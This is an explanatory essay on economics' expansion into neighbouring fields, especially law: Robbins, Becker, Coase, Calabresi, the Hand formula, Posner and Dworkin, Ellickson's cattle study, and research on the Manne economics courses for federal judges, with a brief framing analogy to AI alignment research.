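# Economic Imperialism in the Social Sciences, the Backlash, and the Lessons for AI Alignment

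## What is economic imperialism?

Economic imperialism is the use of economists' methods on subjects that other disciplines regard as their own, such as crime, marriage, voting and the decisions of judges. Historians use the term differently, for the economic side of actual empires. From the 1950s, a fairly small number of economists applied models they had built for prices and markets to law, political science, sociology and the study of the family. Some scholars in those fields adopted the models. Others thought the economists were ignoring what specialists already knew, and organised against them.

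The boundary of economics proper is partly a matter of taste. Lazear (1999), in *Economic Imperialism*, counted consumer choice, the theory of the firm, explicit markets and the macroeconomy as traditional economics, and most other topics as expansion. Lazear, a Stanford economist, thoroughly approved of the expansion. Rothschild (2008) did not, and distinguished a milder form of imperialism from the full-blown one. Supporters of the milder form recommend the economic method to every social science but accept that other methods have their place. Full-blown imperialists think the economic method is more scientific than any other, whatever the subject, and expect to learn nothing from other disciplines. Some authors use the term "economics imperialism", and the political theorist S. M. Amadae prefers "rational choice imperialism".

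AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The field recruits people who know AI systems less well than they know game theory, decision theory and other mathematical methods that aren't tied to any one subject. Economists who moved into law or sociology were once in much the same position.

### How the phrase changed its meaning

The phrase "economic imperialism" originally had a positive meaning in economics. Ralph Souter, a New Zealander teaching at Columbia University, used it in a footnote in 1933, and *Defending Marshall's 'Masterpiece'* (Endres and Donoghue, 2010) credits him with its first use in the field. Souter hoped for an "enlightened and democratic" imperialism, whose practitioners would enter neighbouring fields "to aid and enrich them" and would help those fields grow in their own way. He also thought that economics depended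 on sociology, psychology and technology and could not get far ahead of them, so it had to learn from them too.

By 1969 the term had taken on a harsher meaning, and the economist Kenneth Boulding used "economics imperialism" to describe an attempt by economists to take over the other social sciences. Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice (the economic analysis of voters, politicians and officials as people who pursue their own interests), happily titled a 1972 essay "Economic Imperialism". In a Chicago lecture, *Economics: The Imperial Science?*, Stigler (1984) argued that economics was indeed imperial. He said economists had moved into neighbouring disciplines aggressively and "without any invitations", and had done enough work in four areas to produce a literature and a body of specialists: law, economic history, politics, and the study of social behaviour, by which he meant crime,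 discrimination, marriage and fertility.

Economists had applied their ideas to other subjects before. Stigler quotes Philip Wicksteed, an earlier British economist, on Julius Caesar, who cut short his speech to the troops when the enemy surprised him. Wicksteed thought Caesar was dividing scarce time so that the last minute spent talking was worth as much as the last minute spent moving. But Wicksteed was illustrating a point for economists. Nobody went on to write a manual for generals or tried to change how military historians worked. The word "imperialism" fit the later economists because they did want to change how scholars in other fields worked.

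### Robbins removes the border

Until the 1930s most English-speaking economists defined their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, had learned that definition as a student from a textbook by Edwin Cannan. In a later account quoted by Susan Howson, Robbins said he began to doubt it when he had to prepare lectures on the economics of war for army officers. Cannan had called the political economy of war "a contradiction in terms", apparently because war does nothing for anyone's welfare. Yet Robbins found that he relied heavily on ordinary economic analysis in these lectures.

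In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) set out to replace the old definition. The opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, consists mostly of cases which that definition handles badly. The same theory of wages covers a sewage collector, who is paid for something material, and an orchestra, which is not. Robinson Crusoe's potato digging seems "economic" and his chats with his parrot do not, but if a ship rescued him and he went on the stage with the parrot for a living, the same conversation would have a price.

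Robbins argued that these cases all involve choice under scarcity. A person wants several things, lacks the time or means to get all of them, and could use those means in more than one way. All of these conditions have to hold. Air is useful but so plentiful that nobody gives anything up to breathe it. Manna from heaven might be scarce, but people who can neither trade it nor save it have no decision to make. Economics therefore studies human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses".

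The old definition covered certain kinds of activity, while the new one covers an aspect of almost any activity. Robbins recognized that this left "no limitations on the subject-matter" of economics apart from scarcity itself. He imagined a preacher converting a town of pleasure-seekers to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries for church stone rises, but economists can still analyze the town using the same categories. How the converts divide their hours between prayer and good works is as much an economic question as how they used to divide them between orgies and sleep.

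Robbins's definition covers where economic analysis applies, but he was more modest about where it helps. He thought it was most useful in an exchange economy, where a single decision to buy affects wages, prices and profits in ways nobody can trace without theory. Robinson Crusoe can understand his whole problem without an economist. The later expansion of economics depended on a stronger belief, that people would also learn something new about marriages and elections by using its tools. The definition neither supports nor undermines that belief.

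Souter immediately attacked the definition. According to Endres and Donoghue, his main complaint was that Robbins took people's preferences as given and forbade economists to investigate what lay behind them, although preferences come from experience and history, and people revise them as they learn from mistakes. Robbins attributed many of the objections to misunderstanding. Decades later, sociologists made much the same complaint as Souter.

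Backhouse and Medema (2009), in *Defining economics*, write that economists took about three decades to accept the new definition, and disputed it along the way. They add that the definition could be read as a justification for ventures into other social sciences. In an interview with Singh, *Roger Backhouse On Robbins, Keynes, Samuelson*, Backhouse noted that economists embraced the definition in the 1960s, just as other social scientists were taking up arguments about rational choice, but warned that it is hard to establish whether the definition caused the ventures. Stigler offered a different explanation for them, "with limited confidence". He argued that economic theory had been growing more abstract since the 1890s, and that by 1940 good universities were turning out graduates who used it as a general machine for analysing goals and obstacles, which are found everywhere. He conceded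 that the abstraction also moved the theory further from the economic facts.

### Maximisation, equilibrium, efficiency

Lazear names three ingredients that set economists apart from other social scientists.

Economists start by assuming that people maximise, meaning that they choose what best serves their preferences, given the constraints they face. This approach to explaining behaviour is called rational choice theory. People can be rational in this sense whether their preferences are saintly or vile, and without consciously calculating. The assumption lets economists make definite predictions about cases they have not yet seen, such as how people will respond to a change in a price or penalty.

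In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. An equilibrium can be inefficient. When everyone at a concert is standing, for example, anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, so everyone stays standing. But if they all sat, they would see just as well and rest their legs. In Lazear's account, an economist who sees this inefficiency starts asking useful questions, such as what stops the crowd from reaching the better arrangement and whether ushers or a house rule could fix it.

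Legal scholars often use "efficiency" more loosely, for any change in which total gains exceed total losses. A rule that costs one person 10 dollars and brings another 100 is efficient in this loose sense even if the loser is never compensated. To be efficient in the strict sense, the rule would need the loser's consent.

An obvious worry about the first ingredient is that it can't be proved wrong, because whatever people do, one can say afterwards that they must have wanted to. Stigler raised this himself, using the example of a drunk who wrecks a car and could be said to have efficiently combined a taste for speed with a taste for liquor. He replied that economists also assume people are right, on average, about the consequences of their actions, and that this assumption can turn out false. This is a fair reply, but it fits a little awkwardly with Lazear's remark that when results look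 irrational, economists revise the theory but "almost never drop the assumption" that people are maximising something. The general approach is therefore much harder to refute than any particular model.

### Pricing an hour of leisure

*A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965) is a good example of the method. Gary Becker, who did more than anyone to bring economics into sociology, started from the observation that going to the theatre takes an evening as well as the price of a ticket. Economists already counted a student's lost earnings as part of the cost of college, and Becker proposed treating every other use of time the same way.

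In his model a household buys goods and combines them with its own hours to produce what it really wants, such as a meal or a play seen. Let one unit of activity *i* use *b* units of goods at price *p*, and *t* hours. For a person who earns a wage *w*, the full cost of the activity is

*p·b + w·t*

that is, the money spent plus the earnings given up. There seem to be two limits on this person, one on money and one on hours. Becker pointed out that there is really only one, because an hour taken from leisure and spent at work turns into money. Putting the two together gives

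sum over all activities of (*p·b + w·t*) × amount of the activity = *V + w·T*

where *V* is income from sources other than work and *T* is all the time available. The right-hand side is what the person would have by working every available hour. Every activity draws on that one fund, partly through the shop and partly through the clock.

For example, an afternoon of basketball (leisure A) might take 5 hours and cost $10, while dinner at an expensive restaurant (leisure B) might take 2 hours and cost $100.

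| Hourly wage | Full cost of A | Full cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $60 | $120 |
| $30 | $160 | $160 |
| $50 | $260 | $200 |

Someone who enjoys basketball and dining out equally will play basketball when earning 10 dollars an hour and go out to dinner when earning 50. The choice switches at 30 dollars, even though the person's tastes have not changed. This kind of explanation appealed to economists because, as Lazear admits, they had no good theory of why tastes differ, and it let them explain differences in behaviour by something they could measure.

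The arithmetic assumes that people always give up an hour's pay for an hour of free time. Becker knew that they often give up less, because many firms close in the evenings and at weekends. He used this to explain why a famous liner made sure each Atlantic crossing included a weekend.

Lazear uses the model to explain why well-paid people buy opera tickets and go yachting while badly paid people watch television. A sociologist who thinks that people get a taste for opera from their parents would expect much the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model is true. Becker suggested a sharper test, which compares people who have the same total income but earn different amounts of it by working. Those who earn more of it by working give up more pay for each free hour, so they should lean towards activities that take money rather than time. In 1965 he also wrote that "little systematic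 testing of the theory has been attempted". A generation later, Lazear wrote that market data confirmed the predictions, though he named no study at that point.

### The market test

Lazear proposed what he called the market test, under which economic imperialism succeeds only if the imperialists' analyses influence others. It could pass if political scientists, lawyers and sociologists adopted economists' methods for their own questions, or if economists took their place, "forcing non-economists out of business, as it were". He thought both had happened.

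The adoption of a model doesn't show that it is right. Scholars may adopt a model because it is easy to work with or helps them publish, and they may reject a good one because the mathematics would take years to learn. A professor can teach a bad model for thirty years without finding out that it is bad. Lazear's second way of passing his test is even odder, because economists could in principle take over a subject without persuading anyone who had already studied it.

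Stigler had used a stricter standard, by which economic analysis succeeded if it let scholars explain and predict more than they could without it. For any export from economics, we therefore need to know both who adopted it and whether it explained anything that earlier work had not. Citation counts help only with the first question.

Stigler's own lecture has a case where the answers differ. He thought more economists were working on politics in 1984 than on any other new subject, and he was pleased with some of their results, such as the finding that landowners were usually the main winners from American farm support. But the economists could not explain why such programmes had multiplied in the 1930s and not earlier or later. Stigler had recently tried to work out who had wanted the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, and why they had not wanted it sooner. He said he had not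 improved much on Homer, who explained such events by having the gods intervene.

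## What did economics give legal scholars?

Law is often counted as the field where economic imperialism did best. Małecka's *Economic Imperialism in Law and Economics* quotes Nicholas Mercuro and Steven Medema, who called it the most successful of economists' "imperialistic forays". Lawyers had long used economics in antitrust and taxation, where the law deals explicitly with markets. From the 1960s, a new group applied it to almost everything else, including accidents, divorce and crime, which Becker also modeled.

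"Imperialism" is a slightly odd word for how this began, because lawyers brought much of the economics into law themselves. *Debating Law's Irrelevance* (Medema, 2014) traces the first applications to law professors in the early 1960s. Economists only started analysing legal rules in earnest in the 1970s.

### Coase's rancher and farmer

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase asked what should happen when one business harms another. Most economists of the time would have made a smoky factory pay damages, taxed it, or moved it somewhere else. Coase objected that the harm runs in both directions, and he wanted to know which harm was more serious. In one of his cases, a London confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. Stopping the machines would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, and there would have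 been no quarrel if the doctor had built somewhere else.

His main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. To use simpler numbers than his, suppose the cattle do $300 of damage a year and a fence would cost $200 a year. Suppose also that only the rancher can build it, perhaps because it has to stand on the rancher's land.

If the law makes the rancher liable, the rancher builds the fence, because it costs $200 and the damage would cost $300. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer can offer the rancher $250 to build it, which leaves each of them $50 better off than without the fence. As long as bargaining is free, the fence gets built under either rule, and the law only determines who pays for it.

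Now suppose it costs $150 to strike the deal, in time, lawyers' fees and checking that the rancher maintains the fence. The fence would save $100 more than it costs, which isn't enough to cover the bargaining. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer keeps losing $300 a year.

| | Rancher liable | Rancher not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining is free | Fence built, rancher pays | Fence built, farmer pays |
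| Bargaining costs $150 | Fence built, rancher pays | No fence, farmer loses $300 |

The top row illustrates the Coase theorem, which Stigler named in 1966. As Medema sets it out, the theorem assumes that the law assigns rights clearly and that transaction costs are zero. Transaction costs are what people spend on finding someone to deal with, negotiating, writing a contract and making sure the other side keeps to it. If both assumptions hold, the parties reach the same outcome, the one with the highest total value, whoever had the right to begin with.

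Coase explained the second result with a herd of cattle. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. A liable rancher who keeps the steer has to pay the farmer $3. A rancher who isn't liable could have collected $3 from the farmer for giving the steer up. Either way, keeping it costs $3, so the rancher keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that plus the other expenses.

Sometimes the farmer should be the one to change. In another of Coase's examples, a piece of land earns the farmer $2 a year, and the cattle would destroy $3 worth of the crop on it. A liable rancher could pay the farmer $2.50 to leave the land unplanted, and both would gain. A court or regulator who thought only about restraining the cattle would miss this solution.

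Coase thought that when deals are expensive, a court's decision may determine what people do with their land, so he wanted judges to understand the economic consequences. People often remember him for showing that the law doesn't matter, but that result assumes bargaining is free, which he called "very unrealistic". He also thought regulation might work better than bargaining when smoke affects thousands of people. He suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he said that only detailed study of how markets, firms and governments handled such problems could show where regulation should stop.

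### Calabresi and the cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who had studied economics at Yale and Oxford, published his first article on accident law in 1961, within weeks of Coase's article appearing in print. He hadn't read Coase when he wrote it. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) reports that the only economic question people had been asking about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Coase and Calabresi pointed out that liability also changes how people behave before an accident.

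In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi held that the main job of accident law is to reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose a lawnmower maker can add a guard for $5, and the guard prevents injuries that would cost the average owner $12. Fitting one later would cost the owner $20. If the maker is liable for injuries, it adds the guard and raises the price by about $5. If owners pay for their own injuries, nobody will spend $20 to save $12, and the mowers stay without guards.

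Who is liable matters because few people shopping for a mower know their chances of losing a toe. Fully informed, rational buyers would pay an extra $5 for the safer mower regardless of who was liable. Calabresi rejected a similar argument about factory workers, which held that wages would adjust so that it made no difference whether workers or employers paid for injuries. He replied, in a line Medema quotes, that the theory presupposes "an all knowing, all rational economic world which does not exist".

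Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, list three kinds of cost in Calabresi's scheme: accidents and their prevention, spreading losses so that they don't fall too heavily on one person, and running the legal system. To keep administrative costs low, he favoured strict liability for chosen activities, under which the injurer pays whether or not anyone was careless. He called the existing fault-based system "absurd".

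Posner complains that Calabresi reached this verdict without looking at how the fault system worked. For example, Calabresi wrote that replacing fault with workmen's compensation had made an "enormous" difference to the number of workplace accidents, but he cited no data. Later research left it unclear whether the change had reduced accidents at all, and it may have made workers less careful. Calabresi had a good theory of what to measure, but Posner's criticism that he hadn't measured it is fair, even though Posner preferred the fault system and so wasn't a neutral reader.

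### The Hand formula

Under a fault system, courts must decide whether someone was negligent, meaning they took less care than they should have. A famous test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster badly readjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. Six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. A court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the loss.

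Judge Learned Hand went through the earlier cases on absent bargees and found no general rule. He proposed comparing three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of taking adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into his formula, but suppose it costs $20 a day to keep a bargee on board, the barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose that day, and the loss would be $50,000. Then *P* × *L* is $50, which is more than the $20 cost, so leaving the barge unattended is negligent. On a quiet river where the chance is 1 in 10,000, *P* × *L* is $5, so the bargee can go ashore without the owner being negligent.

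This assumes that a bargee would prevent the whole loss. If a bargee prevented only a quarter of it, the benefit in the busy harbour would be $12.50, less than the $20 cost. Economists therefore compare the cost of each precaution with the expected loss it removes.

The decision was narrow. Hand held that the owner should have had a bargee on board during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand left open the rule for nights, when custom might decide, and remarked that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He used the formula to organise his reasons and could hardly have calculated the answer with it.

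*L* is harder to estimate when an accident might kill someone. Posner describes how economists estimate it partly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If someone wants $500 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, dividing $500 by that risk gives a "value of life" of $5 million. By 2005 most American estimates fell between $4 million and $9 million. These figures are based on the prices of small risks, so someone who would accept $500 for one wouldn't necessarily agree to die for $5 million.

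### Posner's two claims

Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago who later became a federal judge, thought Hand had spelled out what judges had long been doing without saying so. In the 1970s Posner argued that the rules of the common law, the law that judges build up by deciding cases, tend to be efficient, in the loose sense that total gains exceed total losses. By the end of the decade he was also arguing that judges ought to maximise wealth, measured by what people are willing to pay for things.

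Coase had offered some support for the factual claim. He found English judges weighing what a town would lose if they shut down a noisy or smelly trade, often while talking about what was "reasonable". But he also found them relying on old doctrines that he considered about as relevant to the economic problem as "the colour of the judge's eyes".

Posner cites later studies in which liability for negligence reduced accidents, including car accidents. This is good evidence that the law affects behaviour, which matters a lot to anyone designing it, but it doesn't show that judges have picked the most efficient rules. In the barge example, an owner under strict liability, who had to pay for every breakaway, careless or not, would also hire the bargee, because $20 is less than $50. Strict liability and negligence produce the same amount of care here, so an economist could call either efficient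 after the judge had chosen it. To tell which is better, one would need to know what the lawsuits cost and how each rule affects the number of barges in the harbour.

The claim about what judges ought to do was more controversial. Arthur Leff, a Yale law professor, reviewed Posner's textbook in 1974 and objected that willingness to pay depends on having money. By this measure, a starving person with no cash has no demand for bread. What counts as efficient therefore depends on who already owns what, so efficiency can't justify that ownership. Leff thought lawyers were tempted by this approach because they no longer believed that legal principles alone would give them answers, and they hadn't agreed on any other values to use. Posner had conceded in the textbook that economists can't say whether efficiency should come before other values, but he soon made bolder claims.

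The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the bolder version in his essay "Is Wealth a Value?", which later appeared in Spanish as *Es la Riqueza un Valor* (Dworkin, 1996). He imagined a poor, sick man who would sell a beloved book for $2 because he needs medicine, and a rich man who would pay $3 for it on the off chance he might read it someday. If an official takes the book and gives it to the rich man, society's wealth goes up by a dollar. Dworkin denied that this was an improvement in any respect, even a tiny one that justice outweighs. He also disputed the factual claim, arguing that a match between past decisions and an economic formula explains nothing until somebody shows why judges would have followed the formula.

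Posner answered that people consent to wealth-maximising rules in advance, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing. If a negligence rule makes driving and insurance cheaper overall, drivers would choose it, even though a careful driver might later injure one of them and owe nothing. Dworkin objected in *Why Efficiency?* (Dworkin, 1980) that nobody had been asked, and that what people would have agreed to is not the same as consent. Posner's argument works tolerably well for drivers, who could end up on either side of an accident, but not for the owner of the book, who could have seen from the start that he would lose. By 1990 Posner was defending wealth maximisation mainly on practical grounds.

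Calabresi replied to Dworkin too, in an open letter published as *An Exchange* (Calabresi, 1980). He thought efficiency and the distribution of wealth were both means to a just society, and that one couldn't judge either on its own. He did not defend wealth as good in itself. His 1970 book had taken a similar position, making justice a constraint on the whole analysis, although Posner complains that Calabresi never clearly specified the constraint and rarely applied it. Even if the constraint is vague, this position is easier to accept, because it lets a lawyer do the lawnmower calculation without believing that wealth is all that matters.

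### What the ranchers did

For *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986), Robert Ellickson, a Stanford law professor who worked mainly in law and economics, studied how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, northern California, deal with stray cattle. Most of the county is "open range", where ranchers generally aren't liable if their cattle wander onto a neighbour's unfenced land. But since 1945 the county board had "closed" the range in dozens of places, making ranchers there pay for the damage. Each closure replaced one of the two rules in Coase's example with the other, which made the county well suited to the study.

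Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982, with landowners, officials, lawyers, judges and insurance adjusters. He checked what they told him against court files and aerial photographs. The sample was not random and included only 28 landowners, and he suspected a few of them of embellishing their stories.

He found that the liability rule had no effect on the quality of fences between ranches and farms, or on how people settled disputes. The Coase theorem also predicts that the fences would stay the same, but the neighbours were ignoring the law rather than bargaining around it. Almost all of them thought owners should keep their cattle off other people's land, whether the range was open or closed. When an animal strayed, the victim phoned its owner, who was supposed to fetch it quickly and apologise.

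People put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. A rancher whose cattle had eaten some grass might make up for it by helping with the water supply. One landowner lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to the cattle of a rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. Neighbours gossiped about repeat offenders, then threatened to shoot their animals, and occasionally did shoot them. In most years, nobody in the county sued over stray cattle.

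They didn't know the law very well, either. Of 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 could correctly say whether their own land was open or closed, but the county had recently had a furious fight about closing the range. Nobody he met had a complete working knowledge of the rules, and the lawyers and insurance adjusters were in some ways worse informed than the ranchers. One adjuster thought the whole county was closed range.

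Ellickson concluded that the law made no difference to fences "not because transaction costs are low, but because transaction costs are high". Learning the rules and going to court cost more than a bit of trampled grass is worth. His finding counts against the scholars who had taken the story of the rancher and the farmer as a fair description of how neighbours behave. It doesn't refute the Coase theorem, which describes what happens when bargaining is free, or Coase himself, who had complained in 1981 that scholars were studying the world without transaction costs like ancient priests inspecting the entrails of a goose. Coase's broader idea, that people find arrangements that benefit both sides whatever the law says, held up rather well.

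Ellickson admitted to a "disloyal suspicion" that his own camp would have predicted all this less well than its rivals in "law and society", a more sociological school of legal research. That school had known for decades that people who expect to keep dealing with each other avoid lawsuits. Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study had found this among Wisconsin manufacturers. But the two groups had separate journals and conferences and rarely read each other's work. The economists had the clearer theory, but they could have learned from existing research what was wrong with their favourite example.

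The ranchers' system also has limits. Gossip didn't work on Ellis, who cared little about his reputation, and one of his neighbours eventually took him to court. Two drivers who collide are usually strangers with no favours to trade, so the law matters more in such cases, and Hand's and Calabresi's methods are more useful.

### Why lawyers wanted these tools

Posner credits Calabresi's book with a framework simple enough for law professors who had never studied economics. They could ask who was able to prevent a harm most cheaply, whether the subject was pollution, land use or contracts. By 2005 scholars had cited the book 951 times and judges 60 times. Coase's article was just as adaptable. Medema counts about two dozen citations of it by legal scholars in the 1960s, on subjects as different as landlords and airport congestion.

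Małecka reports that Robert Cooter, an economist who works on law, thought economists had found a niche because legal scholarship lacked quantitative reasoning. Some lawyers objected that the new work was abstract, untested and no help in a courtroom. Other critics saw it mainly as a way to promote free-market politics. Mattei (2005), in *The Rise and Fall of Law and Economics*, adds an explanation specific to the United States. The country has so many state and federal courts that lawyers constantly meet competing answers to the same legal question, and efficiency gives them a way to choose.

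Mattei believed that the movement's intellectual prestige was already falling, even as bodies like the World Bank promoted some of its most simplistic ideas. But the Coase theorem and the Hand formula were still standard material in American law schools in 2025 and 2026. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, defines negligence mainly by the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions, the three variables in the Hand formula.

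## Did economics training change how judges ruled?

Most federal judges in the 1970s had left law school before law schools taught Coase or Calabresi. Henry Manne, a law professor with a Chicago law degree, set out to teach them economics. Almost half of federal judges took his course between 1976 and 1999. Records survive of who attended and when, so economists could check whether judges ruled differently after taking it. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, reports the results, and the October 2024 manuscript (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024) describes the data and checks in detail.

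### Two weeks in Florida

Manne ran the Economics Institute for Federal Judges through his Law and Economics Center, which started at the University of Miami and ended up at George Mason University. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) recounts that Manne knew no federal judges when he invited them all to the first course, at a resort in Key Largo in November 1976. The centre paid their expenses. Manne hoped for 25 judges and got 19. Butler isn't a neutral source, since he once directed the centre and calls Manne his benefactor, though he also says working for Manne was the most exasperating experience of his career.

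The first course lasted two and a half weeks, and later ones lasted at least two weeks. Classes could start at nine in the morning and end at ten at night, and Manne spread the instructors around the dinner tables to steer the conversation towards economics. The judges learned about supply and demand, monopoly, property rights, the Coase theorem and some statistics. Manne had a stock answer, "that's your problem", when they asked how to use what they had learned in court.

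The lecturers included liberals such as Paul Samuelson and conservatives such as Milton Friedman. But according to a former director, Samuelson usually talked about personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter explained how the weather affects wine prices. The conservatives talked more about policy. Armen Alchian, for example, said he wouldn't clean Los Angeles's air even if he could do it by magic, because rents would rise in poor Black neighbourhoods where tenants paid less in exchange for living with smog. He was right that cleaner air can raise rents, but the tenants would also benefit from breathing it.

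Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors in 1980 and reported that at almost any time, some of them had a case before a federal judge. Manne accepted judges in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting the ones a donor wanted to reach.

Judges of both parties liked the course, which had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s. Ruth Bader Ginsburg attended in 1982 with 18 other judges (Guo, 2022, *How economics retreats made a strong impression on federal judges*). Robert Carter, a district judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, but he left the course weighing the cost of a social good against the gain. George Mason's centre has continued to teach judges, and the Mason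 Judicial Education Program's *Past Events* page lists many later economics institutes.

### Comparing early and late attenders

Ash and colleagues matched the attendance records to about 200,000 published cases from the federal appeals courts, called circuit courts, between 1970 and 2005. They also used about a million criminal sentences from the federal trial courts, called district courts, between 1992 and 2003.

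They couldn't simply look at each judge before and after the course, because the federal courts as a whole were growing more conservative. Instead they compared each judge's change with the change in colleagues who took the course in a different year. Suppose Judge A attends in 1980 and Judge B in 1984. Between 1979 and 1981, A goes from ruling against agencies 40 percent of the time to 60 percent, while B goes from 40 to 45. The estimated effect of the course is A's 20 points minus B's 5, or 15 points. With many judges, this becomes a regression:

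*outcome* = *judge* + *court and year* + *γ* × *after the course* + *error*

The first term controls for whatever is constant about a judge, such as the party of the appointing president, and the second controls for whatever affected everyone on that court that year. *γ* is the effect of the course.

The main comparison includes only judges who attended the course at some point. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to go, and future attenders already used more economic language than their colleagues. Among attenders, though, party didn't predict when they went. When the course was full, late applicants had to wait for a later session, so the timing was partly luck. Most courts also assign cases at random, and judges didn't get more economics cases after the course than before.

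This is a sensible design, but it can only measure the course's effect in the first few years, because the comparison judges eventually take it too. It also can't measure how the course would have affected judges who never took it.

### Language, agencies and prison

The ranges below are rough 95 percent intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome in the years after the course | Estimated change | Range |
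|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Chance of a prison sentence | 6 percentage points | 1 to 12 |
| Length of sentence | 20 percent | 0 to 43 |

Ash and colleagues measured how close each opinion's vocabulary was to words such as "externalities", "deterrence" and "market". The effect was larger before 1987, at about half a standard deviation, but it disappears over judges' whole careers, perhaps because everyone else was picking up the vocabulary too. The judges seem to have adopted the economic concepts but not the statistical methods, since they didn't start using more statistical language.

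The result on agencies matters more, because appeals court rulings are nearly always final. In one influential case from 1993, Grady Jolly, a graduate of the course, rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to make companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. He objected to the agency's "unrestrained spending discretion". A single case can't show what the course did, and the average effect is also open to doubt, because in most versions of the analysis judges had already been moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended. The drift disappears with some reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out that judges signed up because their views were changing.

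In the manuscript's summary table, judges voted against these agencies 87 percent of the time on average. A judge at that average could rise by only 13 points, so a 16-point increase is possible only for judges who started at 84 percent or lower. This casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction.

The prison result is surprising because Manne's curriculum didn't emphasise criminal law, and economics doesn't clearly favour harsher sentences. Longer sentences might deter crime, but prisons are expensive, and Becker preferred fines. The estimate for whether a defendant goes to prison is fairly stable, including when judges who never attended are added to the sample. It is less robust to the possibility that the judges who attended may already have been on a different sentencing trend. The estimate for sentence length is less reliable.

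Ash and colleagues report an increase of 8 points in prison sentences for non-drug crimes and about 5 for drug crimes, though only the first is statistically significant. They connect the difference to Friedman, who always opened his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, but the two estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance. In a footnote to their March 2019 draft, they had reported that the largest effects were for drug crimes.

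### Findings that shrank

In the abstract of a working paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) also reported that judges issued more conservative decisions in economics cases and favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. Neither result appears in the abstract of the 2026 article.

The finding on conservative decisions relied on only the 5 percent of cases that researchers had coded by hand as liberal or conservative. The October 2024 manuscript still reports a short-run effect of 30 percentage points, based on 800 votes, but with a warning to interpret it cautiously. Over judges' whole careers, the estimate falls to 5 points with a standard error of 7, so the true effect could well be zero.

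For antitrust, the 2022 paper reported a significant effect in some versions of the analysis but not in others. In the later manuscript, the main short-run estimate is about 1 point with a standard error of 15. The career-long estimates are all positive, but most are too noisy to distinguish from zero. Ash and colleagues had too few antitrust cases to tell whether the course changed antitrust rulings.

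The 2019 draft attributed 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism since the 1970s to the course, but by 2024 that estimate had also fallen, to 10 percent. The newer estimate comes from multiplying the 5-point effect by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. Since the true effect could be zero, the course's share of the rise could also be zero.

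An earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), also reported that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had taken the course. The later manuscript finds little evidence of this across all the cases, though it quotes one possible example, a 1981 antitrust opinion that explains marginal cost at length, by a judge who had never attended the course but sat with one who had.

### Antitrust and the consumer

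The weak antitrust result is a little awkward, because economists changed antitrust more than any other area of American law. In the 1960s the Supreme Court used the antitrust laws for several purposes, including protecting small traders from larger, more efficient rivals. Robert Bork, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the laws should serve only consumer welfare. On this view, a merger that ruins inefficient competitors is acceptable if consumers gain.

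Bork's "consumer welfare" was closer to efficiency in the loose sense, because he counted producers' gains too. Suppose a merger saves two firms $10 million a year and lets them charge their customers $6 million more. Bork's test would tend to allow it because the gains exceed the losses, while a test that counted only the effect on customers would block it. American courts and agencies have mostly talked about the effect on customers.

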